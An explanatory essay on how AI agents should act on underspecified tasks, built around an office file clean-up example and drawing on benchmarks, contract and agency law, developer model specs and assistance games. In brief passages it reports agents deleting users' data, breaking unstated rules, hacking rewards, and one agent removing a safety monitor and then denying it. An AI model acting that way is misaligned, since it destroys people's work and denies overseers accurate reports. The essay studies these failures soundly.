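# Acting well on underspecified tasks and learning on the job

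## What is an underspecified task, and what is learning on the job?

An underspecified task is one whose description leaves open what to do in some of the situations that the person or system doing it will meet. Most tasks that people give one another are underspecified, and whoever does the work fills the gaps from common knowledge and habit, or asks. An AI system has to fill them some other way. It could learn to do so from its own work after its makers have put it to use, which is called "learning on the job". The wording goes back to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which describes AERA, an experimental system meant to become "increasingly better at behaving in underspecified circumstances" while it worked. How AI systems fill these gaps now matters in practice, because language-model agents work on real files in real offices.

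### The shared drive

Suppose an office's shared drive is nearly full. On Monday, the office manager tells an AI agent, which has permission to move and delete files, to free up space by Friday. The manager doesn't mention the signed contracts from 2015, the half-finished drafts that colleagues keep there, or the files that exist nowhere else.

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. This one lists folders, reads file dates and issues commands. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Here that is the manager, or perhaps the whole company, and the difference matters when the drafts belong to another department. The *specification* is everything the agent receives about its task, including instructions, goals, constraints and any reward. The *objective* is what the agent's choices optimise for, which may differ from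 what the principal wants.

Researchers often state an objective as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions. A crude one for the drive would be R = g, where g is the number of gigabytes the agent has freed by Friday evening. An agent scores 200 whether it clears 200 gigabytes of duplicate installers or 200 gigabytes of sole copies. The survival of the sole copies is an *omitted value*, something the principal cares about that the objective leaves out. The manager in the example writes an English sentence instead of a formula. The agent still has an objective in this sense, but it comes from both its training and the instruction, so nobody can determine it from the instruction alone.

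### Three gaps

The agent may not know some facts about its situation, such as which folders are large, which files have a backup, or who has a document open. These are *unknown circumstances*, and the agent can often find them out by looking. It may also not know how to do the job, for instance whether compressing old video saves much space, or how to move a folder without breaking the links to it. These are *unknown means*, and manuals and practice help with them. *Unstated ends* are what the principal wants, or wants to avoid, but has not said.

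To decide what to keep, the agent needs a premise about what its principal cares about, however closely it examines the drive. Suppose it establishes that a contract from 2015 is the only copy and that nobody has opened it for six years. A manager who expects a lawsuit would want it kept, while one whose lawyers have asked for expired records to go would want it deleted, even if both accept every fact the agent has found. The drive may hold clues, such as a retention policy or a folder named "do not delete", but these help only because they are evidence about what people want.

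In some real clean-up disasters, the owner's goal was clear, but the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes how Sebastien Guillemot, tired of AI agents leaving junk in a temporary folder, asked Anthropic's Claude for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards. During a safety test of the script, Claude wiped Guillemot's data folder, which held 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave a similar explanation for a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6. Most often, he said, the model had full access and no sandbox, tried to set up a temporary home directory, and deleted the real one by mistake. A sandbox or a check on the file path can prevent many such mistakes. The office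 agent, by contrast, could delete the contracts even if every command worked as intended.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests for that other kind of failure. In one example, much like the office case, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space and assumes that active projects and files without backups will be kept. A language model simulates the user's device. The agent sees the available apps and actions but not the hidden rules, and a second model grades its actions against a checklist that includes, for example, whether it checked for a backup before its first deletion. Across 205 scenarios, the best of 16 models met every item in 48.3% of them. That figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. The models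 are also several releases old. Trick questions don't explain the failures, though, because two independent experts had to agree that each requirement was one that users generally share and that an agent could discover by exploring.

### Requests that look complete

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, while an underspecified request lacks information the agent needs to succeed. The researchers took tasks that agents could already do, at least in part, deleted pieces of the instructions, and ran agents on the shortened instructions. For example, "List top customers" lacks a constraint, since "top" could mean by revenue or by number of orders. "Use the latest dataset" lacks an input, since the dataset's location is missing.

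Some deletions left no visible gap in the request. Removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, which an agent can carry out exactly as written and still not do what the requester wanted. Pu and colleagues made 233 candidates from a set of simulated office jobs, classed 18 like this as new tasks, and discarded them. That is a sensible choice for a study of when agents should ask questions, but the definition of an underspecified task at the start of this section deliberately includes such requests, including "free up space by Friday".

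Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens in such cases. They write a specification as a triple (g, c, k): the goal, the context needed to reach it, and the constraints on permitted actions. They blurred or removed one part at a time and always scored the agent against the full original. The experiment covered 48 tasks and five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all. These are the averages with everything stated, and with one part missing:

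| Specification | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or the context is missing, the work mostly stays unfinished, and a principal will notice that. When the constraints are missing, agents in these tasks finish as often as before, but only 4.7% of runs break no unstated rule, and the finished work does little to reveal the violations. This figure doesn't measure disobedience, because the agents hadn't been told the rules they broke and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. Nor does it measure poor inference in cases where nothing pointed to the rule.

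### What makes behaviour goal-directed

The definition of an agent above used the phrase "in pursuit of a goal", which is harder to define than it looks. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One takes the rules and searches through the possible continuations for the best move, a method called minimax. The other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. They play identically. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone.

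On Shah's account, to call a system goal-directed is to predict that it will do whatever would best achieve a particular goal, even in new circumstances. A script that deletes everything older than three years resembles the table. If someone restores an archive on Wednesday and every file takes on that day's date, the script finds nothing to delete. An agent trying to free space would notice that the drive is still full and try something else, perhaps emptying the recycle bins or moving a finished project to cheaper storage. Goal-directed behaviour is attractive for underspecified tasks because the manager cannot list every situation in advance, and a goal still applies in the situations left out.

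But the goal carries over whether or not it is the right one. An agent that pursues only gigabytes will treat a write-protected folder as another obstacle to reaching Friday's total.

Shah acknowledges that searching over actions for the best one is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. Many humans pursue goals without any goal "baked into the brain", and a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A has no real goal. The account also has to exclude goals like "follow exactly this table", which would make everything goal-directed, and Shah has no theory of how to exclude them. People may also describe a system as pursuing a goal only because they do not know how it works, in which case the description is a poor guide to what the system will do in extreme situations. For the office agent, one can at least test the prediction by changing something about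 the drive and watching what the agent does.

### Learning from experience

The standard definition of machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell in 1997. A program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this definition. For the office agent, T might be clean-up jobs, E the jobs it has done and any complaints, and P the gigabytes it frees per hour.

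Someone has to choose P, and that choice determines whether a change counts as learning under Mitchell's definition. If P is gigabytes freed per hour, an agent has learned when it discovers that old contracts are large and that nobody stops it from deleting them, because it will free more gigabytes per hour next time. If P were instead based on how many files people later needed and could not find, the same change would count as a decline.

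The timing of learning also matters. Before deployment, developers train the model on large amounts of text and practice tasks, and the office agent starts work on Monday with what it learned from them. Within a session, it can also use what it has just seen or heard. If a colleague writes on Tuesday morning that the legal department's folder is off limits, the agent can respect that for the rest of the session without any change to the underlying model, because it can still read the message. It loses the lesson when the session ends unless something preserves it, so learning across sessions requires a lasting change. Pu, Gao and colleagues list the places where current systems make such changes: the model itself, its prompts, memories, tools and workflows. For example, the agent might write "legal folder: never delete" in a file that it reads at the start of every job.

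*On-the-job learning* is this last kind, a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by its experience after deployment. The change doesn't have to be an improvement, so the term covers both the note about the legal folder and the discovery that nobody stops the deletion of contracts.

### Why no specification is complete

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, gives a reason to doubt that even a more careful manager could have written a long enough message. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system would have sufficient knowledge if it knew a procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it had the time and computing capacity to run that procedure. Wang assumes that an intelligent system normally has neither,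 because it is finite (its processing capacity is roughly constant), works in real time (new tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a time limit) and is open (nothing restricts the content of what it may encounter or what people may ask of it).

The drive example fits this description. If the drive holds 400,000 files and the agent needs two seconds to judge each one in turn, the job takes more than nine days. The Friday deadline is four days away, and colleagues keep adding files.

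A complete specification would have to include what to do in every situation the agent may meet, and nobody can list all those situations in an open environment. Wang describes this as a limit on the system, which cannot depend on predetermined procedures, but the manager who writes the instruction also has limited knowledge and time. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) gives the example of an hour's walk through a city, where so many things interact that no one could compute the right responses beforehand and store them in a table. Nivel and colleagues built AERA on the same assumption, and economists make a similar point about contracts. An instruction can cover every case and still leave out knowledge the agent needs. For example, "free up space and delete nothing that anyone will miss" applies to every file on the drive but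 doesn't tell the agent which files people will miss.

For related reasons, an agent cannot guarantee optimal behaviour. A prediction that past experience supports well can still turn out to be wrong. For example, auditors may request a folder next week that nobody has touched for six years. A deadline also forces the agent to leave some possibilities unexamined, including some it knows are relevant, and the best plan may be among them. We can still ask the agent for its best effort, which is the standard in Wang's earlier paper, *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), and which Nivel and colleagues adopted for AERA. Some efforts are better than others. An agent that checks for backups before it deletes anything has a better strategy than one that does not, even though neither can guarantee the best result.

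Wang's assumption that a system has insufficient knowledge and resources applies when the system starts a task, so it can hold even if the system finishes the task to everyone's satisfaction. The assumption describes the system's overall situation and allows for simple tasks where knowledge and time suffice. For Wang, adaptation is the attempt to adjust to the past, whether or not it helps. If the future turns out differently, the adjustment may make things worse. Mitchell's definition, by contrast, counts only improvement as learning.

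Thórisson, who also worked on AERA, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far but wants to add that people, or the system itself, can put arbitrary constraints on the adaptation. His examples are doing the dishes before noon and doing them without breaking any. People tend to state the deadline but rarely think to say that nothing should be broken. Similarly, the office manager mentioned Friday but not the contracts.

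## What counts as good behaviour when the instructions run out?

Wang and AERA's builders ask an agent for its best effort but don't specify what the effort should aim to achieve. One agent could try its hardest to follow the office manager's exact words, and another to work out what the manager had in mind, and the shared drive would look different on Friday depending on which agent did the job. An agent could use at least five standards, each of which gives sensible results for some files and bad results for others.

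### Five standards and the shared drive

Under *literal obedience*, the agent does what the words require and nothing else. This works poorly for a request like "free up space by Friday", which the agent could satisfy by deleting one old installer or by wiping every contract from 2015. It works better for prohibitions. If the manager writes "don't touch the legal folder", an agent that looks for the purpose behind the words may find grounds for an exception, but the manager may have written the rule to avoid debate about exceptions.

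Another standard is to *maximise the stated objective*. Under the crude reward R = g, the best possible result is an empty drive. The damage starts well before that, because looking for backups takes time the agent could spend deleting. Economists have studied the same problem with employees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recount Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can work better. By the same logic, designers of AI systems should sometimes weaken the reward for what they can measure. Capping the reward at 200 gigabytes, for example, would at least remove the incentive to delete more than that.

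Most people would probably say that the agent should *do what the principal would have wanted*. This usually works for the contracts, but it could mean what the manager would want now or what the manager would want after learning the facts. If the manager wrongly believes that the lawyers hold copies, the manager would approve the deletion today and regret it after learning the truth. An agent that goes by what the better-informed manager would want gets this case right, but it could use the same reasoning to overrule almost anything the manager asks for. Even a perfect guess about the manager's wishes can lead to bad behaviour, because the manager might be delighted to lose a folder of staff complaints about the manager.

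An agent that *follows the norms of the setting* would keep that folder. The company's retention policy applies to the manager too, and so does the courtesy of asking colleagues before deleting their drafts. But some offices have poor norms. If the custom is never to delete anything, that may be why the drive is full, and an agent that follows the custom will free no space.

Finally, the agent could *take only reversible actions*, for example by moving files to an archive for a month before anyone erases them. This requires the least insight into what people want. But if the archive is on the same drive, moving files there frees no space. And reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. If an agent moves personnel files to a badly secured storage service, it can move them back, but a stranger may have read them by then. Sometimes the task requires an irreversible action, as when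 the law obliges the company to erase a former employee's records.

### Incomplete contracts

People work under incomplete instructions all the time without settling on one of these standards. The computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield explain how people do this and ask whether AI systems could do the same.

In economics, an ideal *complete contingent contract* fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A perfect reward function would do the same for an AI system. In practice, neither exists. A seemingly complete contract such as "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out exceptions that the parties intend: the seller needn't deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas.

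Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of them also apply to reward functions. Neither the people drafting a contract nor the engineers designing a reward can think of everything, and both stop early because thinking and drafting cost money. A contract may leave out something that no court could verify, just as a reward function may leave out something that no known technique can teach. "Keep the files that matter" is hard to turn into a formula because file systems don't record importance. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, and designers do the same when they plan to revise a reward after watching the system work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so better engineering alone won't remove them.

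One economic remedy is to settle who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation. Under a well-known result, a business should belong to whichever party's decisions outside the contract most affect its value. Sometimes that means selling the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of every choice. The equivalent for an AI system would be giving it the true human utility function (a complete numerical statement of what people value), which nobody can write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which designers add signals from the wider enterprise to the reward for a narrow task. The office agent's reward might include later complaints about missing files as well as gigabytes.

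They put more weight on the legal remedy, and illustrate it with an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase stands in its path. The robot is rewarded for carrying boxes and isn't penalised for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover walks around the vase, even though the mover's contract doesn't mention vases either.

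A court would read into the mover's contract an implied term against breaking the client's property, and could award damages. The client could also sack the mover or warn other customers, and most movers would feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so the client can risk a contract that doesn't mention vases. This shared understanding also protects the mover, since no reasonable person would think the contract requires the mover to finish the job after the client has locked the door.

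To use this support, an AI system would need two abilities. It would have to predict whether the community around it would judge an action wrongful in the circumstances, and it would have to count that judgment as a cost when it chooses. For the office agent, one could write

R = g − c × p,

where p is the estimated probability that people would condemn a deletion and c is the price of condemnation, measured in gigabytes. With c = 100, deleting a 3-gigabyte folder that has a 50% chance of causing outrage scores 3 − 50 = −47, so the agent leaves it alone. (The formula is only an illustration. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the idea in words.) Someone still has to set c, and one price can't suit both a lost lunch menu and a lost contract, so some of the original gap remains.

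Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the system has to infer the norms from the setting it is in. They consider loading it with a list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and a general rule such as "minimise your impact" doesn't work either. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They also distinguish learning norms from learning one person's preferences, such as the manager's, because a norm like the rule against binning a colleague's draft is a pattern in how a group behaves.

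### Where the analogy strains

Much of contract theory deals with agents who have interests of their own. A mover would rather rest than work, so the client has to make work worthwhile. An AI system starts with no such interests, and in principle its designer sets its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the conflict returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then scores well at their expense. That seems right for an agent rewarded for gigabytes. It is less obvious for a language model trained on many kinds of text and feedback, which may have no single score to maximize.

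The penalties are harder to transfer, as they acknowledge, because software can't go bankrupt or lose friends. The internal side might carry over, meaning the anticipation of blame that Adam Smith described as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". But while the mover who misjudges the vase pays for it, the company pays when the office agent underestimates p, and the agent will go on underestimating p unless somebody notices and corrects it. If thousands of offices use the same model, they may all suffer the same misjudgment.

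In 2018 the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of knowledge of norms. Today's language models have read a great deal about offices and would have little trouble explaining why one shouldn't delete the only copy of something. Yet the agents in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests often missed requirements that most users would take for granted. An agent that can state a norm evidently won't always look for the facts that make it apply.

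### What the law asks of a human agent

Agency law deals with the office case more directly, since it governs people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), such as brokers, lawyers and many employees. The American Law Institute summarises the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which courts often follow. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct express or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when they act. An agent who knew the principal meant something else can't rely on a literal reading of the instructions. The principal's secret wishes don't count if no reasonable person could have guessed them.

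An agent should doubt that a general instruction covers an act that would bring the principal serious legal consequences beyond the task itself. A clerk told to free up space could reasonably assume permission to delete duplicate installers, but would need more than that instruction to destroy the only signed copy of a contract. The clerk also owes the principal reasonable care, obedience to lawful instructions, and any information the principal would want. After finding that the 2015 contracts exist nowhere else, the clerk should tell the manager, even though nobody asked for a report.

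Under the older Restatement (Second) of 1958, an agent who meets an unforeseen situation and can't practicably reach the principal may do what seems reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. If the drive is about to fill up at three in the morning and halt the payroll, the clerk may move some large folders elsewhere and explain later that morning. A reversible step like this is easier to defend than a deletion, but the legal test is whether the step was reasonable.

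These duties don't bind the AI agent, because the 2006 Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Responsibility for the lost contract therefore falls on people and companies. But a developer can use the duties to describe good behaviour, and they fit the drive better than any of the five standards alone. They require an agent to start from the principal's intention, interpret it in light of custom, and take more care as the stakes rise.

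### When every option breaks a rule

Reading the norms correctly isn't enough if they conflict. The retention policy may require the agent to keep seven years of project files, while meeting the Friday deadline requires 200 gigabytes of disk space that the agent could free only by deleting them. Jones, Wray and Laird's AAAI-26 conference paper, *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (2026), examines situations where no available action satisfies every rule, norm and goal.

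Jones and colleagues sort such conflicts by cause. Sometimes the rules contradict each other or appeal to values with no common measure, and designers can often find these clashes beforehand. Sometimes the rules are consistent but the situation makes it impossible to obey them all, for instance because time or space runs out, or because obeying one rule prevents obeying another. Uncertainty about the facts can cause a conflict or make it worse. In the case of the drive, the conflict comes mostly from a shortage of space, but also involves a good deal of uncertainty. Jones and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that arise from the situation, because nobody can anticipate all of those.

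In one of their examples, an uncrewed naval ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, it is alerted that a sailor went overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still get home, not counting the fuel for the rescue itself. The researchers simulated 1,000 such incidents under policies that weighed the rescue against the return, with different fuel margins. Some policies seemed to strike a sensible balance, and searching further would have saved few extra sailors. But in some runs the ship found the sailor, then left them in the water and headed home because the calculation favoured it. People tend to treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in the water. A policy that let the ship give up only before it had spotted the sailor did nearly as well overall and never abandoned anyone it had found.

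An acceptable risk can become unacceptable once the agent knows whom or what it affects. The office manager might tolerate a small chance that a clean-up destroys the only copy of some unknown file, but still be furious if the agent identified such a file and deleted it anyway. A fixed penalty for each lost file would not account for what the agent knew.

In another example, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because it has the same duty to all four ships. The agent therefore has to treat the duty as a matter of costs and compare its options. Jones and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times too, scoring each policy by the ransom it avoided. Choosing the ship with the highest expected saving, based on its likely ransom and the chance of arriving before the pirates boarded, beat going to the nearest or the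 most valuable ship. That isn't surprising, since the winning policy maximises something very close to the score.

In a more useful variation, command sends a memo that merchant ships of all sizes are now getting water cannons to fight off pirates. An agent that ignores the memo may rush to a ship that could have defended itself and leave a helpless one to the pirates. Because of its source, the memo deserves much more weight than the same claim in a random social media post. Likewise, "safe to delete" deserves more weight in a message from the records office than in an unsigned text file.

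In the last example, which has no numbers, the ship must choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon and deals with the pirates first. The drone normally tracks lifeboats, so the solution depends on noticing that it could serve another purpose. An office agent facing a conflict between the retention policy and the deadline might similarly satisfy both by compressing the project files or renting more storage.

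Jones and colleagues derive from these cases seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs, including what its rules mean, what else its tools can do, how far to trust a piece of information, and what type of conflict it faces. They checked ten earlier approaches against the list. None covered all seven, and none fully represented the type of conflict or whether a given fact or strategy would help resolve it.

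The study is more a careful analysis of a problem than a test of agents. The researchers didn't ask anyone what the ship should do, so they judged what was "aligned with human expectations" from their own reading of familiar norms. They also assumed that the relevant knowledge was available to the agent, whereas the office agent may have to open thousands of files before it discovers a conflict.

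### What developers ask of their models

Several developers now publish their own answers to this question, including OpenAI, Anthropic and, since September 2026, Microsoft. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

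The Spec is now based on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and it includes a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. Care includes following the relevant social and professional norms, and harm minimisation includes attention to foreseeable consequences. OpenAI has therefore combined several of the standards above and put the principal's intention first.

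Guessing what people would have wanted is also risky. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a criticism of both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should consider how the user might react to relevant information and raise it where appropriate, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision already made. If the manager wrongly believes that the lawyers have copies of the contracts, the agent should correct the mistake before deleting anything. If the manager still wants them deleted after hearing the facts, the agent shouldn't quietly overrule that decision.

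According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, the Model Spec also forbids a model to override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank with preferences it infers from context, and a model shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. A manager who let the agent delete last month's drafts from the drive hasn't given it permission to delete every draft from now on. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. One example in the Spec is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks first if the bank details have changed.

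Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations point to the same answer. The invoice example has this weakness, since changed bank details are a classic sign of fraud, whereas a contract that nobody has opened for six years gives no such warning. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects down to a level where users can explicitly override it, though the change may make little practical difference. GPT must still treat its side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

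The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec is a set of principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, but it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that the person wouldn't think to mention. For example, a programmer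 who asks for help with some code presumably doesn't want it in a different programming language. Anthropic also suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, which is close to agency law's reasonable agent.

The two approaches would probably treat the 2015 contracts alike but may differ on the folder of complaints. Under the chain of command, much depends on whether the company has given the agent a retention rule that outranks the manager's instruction. A conscientious professional would hesitate even without such a rule. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a written rule, but good character, if training can produce it, covers situations that no rule addresses. Both developers also want their models to check with a person before some high-stakes or destructive steps, so the agent still has to judge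 when a step is risky enough to justify interrupting the manager.

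## When should a system ask, and when should it act on its best guess?

With a few made-up numbers, one can work out whether a single folder on the shared drive is worth a question. Suppose that deleting the folder is worth +10 if it is junk and −200 if it is the only copy of something people need. Asking the manager costs 1, for the interruption and the wait. If the manager says no, the folder stays where it is, which is worth 0. The agent can also archive the folder on cheaper storage, which is worth 6 whether or not it is junk. An agent that is 90% sure the folder is junk can then compare its options:

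- Delete: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11
- Ask: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8
- Archive: 6

So the agent should ask, even though its guess is probably right. If q is the chance that the folder is the only copy, deleting is worth 10 − 210q and asking is worth 9 − 10q. Deleting is better only when 200q is less than 1, or q is below 0.5%.

| Chance of a sole copy | Delete | Ask | Archive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
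| 0.1% | 9.79 | 8.99 | 6 | Delete |
| 1% | 7.9 | 8.9 | 6 | Ask |
| 10% | −11 | 8 | 6 | Ask |
| 40% | −74 | 5 | 6 | Archive |

Above 30%, the manager is so likely to say no that the agent does better to archive the folder without asking. (If it could still archive the folder after a no, asking would remain the best choice up to 75%.)

An agent needs a lot of experience before it can put the chance that the next folder isn't junk below 0.5%. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated cases, puts that chance at 1/(n + 2) after n similar folders that were all junk. The chance is still 4.5% after 20 folders and falls below 0.5% only after more than 198. The rule also assumes that the next folder comes from the same population as the others, and 199 folders of old installers are weak evidence about a folder of contracts. A quick check for a backup may be more useful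 than all of these precedents.

The answer is sensitive to the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty were 4 instead of 1, the agent should never ask. It should delete when q is below 1.9% and archive otherwise. The calculation also depends on the values +10 and −200, which the agent also has to estimate because the manager never supplied them.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

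Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this kind of uncertainty should be the foundation of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. An agent with the reward R = g, where g is the number of gigabytes freed, fits this model. It has no reason to ask about the contracts, because its objective already determines their value.

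Russell would replace the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions. Russell finds it puzzling that most of them went on treating the objective as known.

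One possible reason is that uncertainty about the objective matters only if the agent could get more evidence about what people want, for example from the manager's reply. An agent that is 90% sure about a folder and can't learn any more should behave exactly as if it knew that deletion was worth −11.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that watches a person drink coffee every morning could infer that coffee is rewarding. Its goal should then be for the person to have coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself.

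The game has two players, a human and a robot (which can be any AI system), and this definition:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. R is a reward function with a parameter θ, drawn from the set Θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. In the office, θ would represent the manager's priorities, such as how much a signed contract matters compared with a gigabyte of free space.

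Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming these as separate goals. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out the teaching because it assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

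Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially considers every θ equally likely, it learns from this choice only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the person is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Similarly, a manager might spend ten minutes sorting one mixed folder in front of the agent, even though deleting the largest files would free space faster.

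*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a built-in limit on what an agent can learn by watching someone who isn't teaching. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, no such action can prove that the person has the first goal. Suppose the manager wants either only old installers gone or all old files gone, and the agent considers these equally likely. A manager with the first goal would start with an installer, while one with the second would be as likely to start with an old video as with an installer. If the manager deletes an installer first, the probability of the first goal rises from one half to two thirds. The agent can't rule out the second goal even if it assumes the manager is perfectly rational, so it has a reason to ask.

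### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI system should treat even a reward function as evidence of what its designer intended. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence in others.

In one example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, but a reward that did would have produced the same behaviour on every map she tested. The robot therefore can't tell from Alice's choice of reward whether she minds lava.

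Formally, they assume that a designer who really wants w* is likely to write down a stated reward w̃ to the extent that w̃ produces good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃])

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over intended rewards from the stated reward.

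The researchers tested this on simulated grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that inferred the range of the designer's possible intentions and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. It also coped better with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings and the stated reward relied on only one of them. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. The method did less well when the designer had defined the reward using a classifier trained on the familiar terrain types, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

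In the shared drive example, the manager may have pictured old installers when writing "free up space". For those files, "count the gigabytes" and "count the gigabytes but never lose a sole copy" lead to the same deletions, so the manager's silence about contracts isn't evidence that contracts don't matter.

But a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. It would steer around a giant pot of gold. An office agent that planned this way might refuse to delete any type of file that the manager hadn't mentioned. The researchers expected a better solution to depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. They assumed that the robot's list of possible rewards included something close to the true one, and they generated the stated rewards themselves rather than studying how real designers make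 mistakes.

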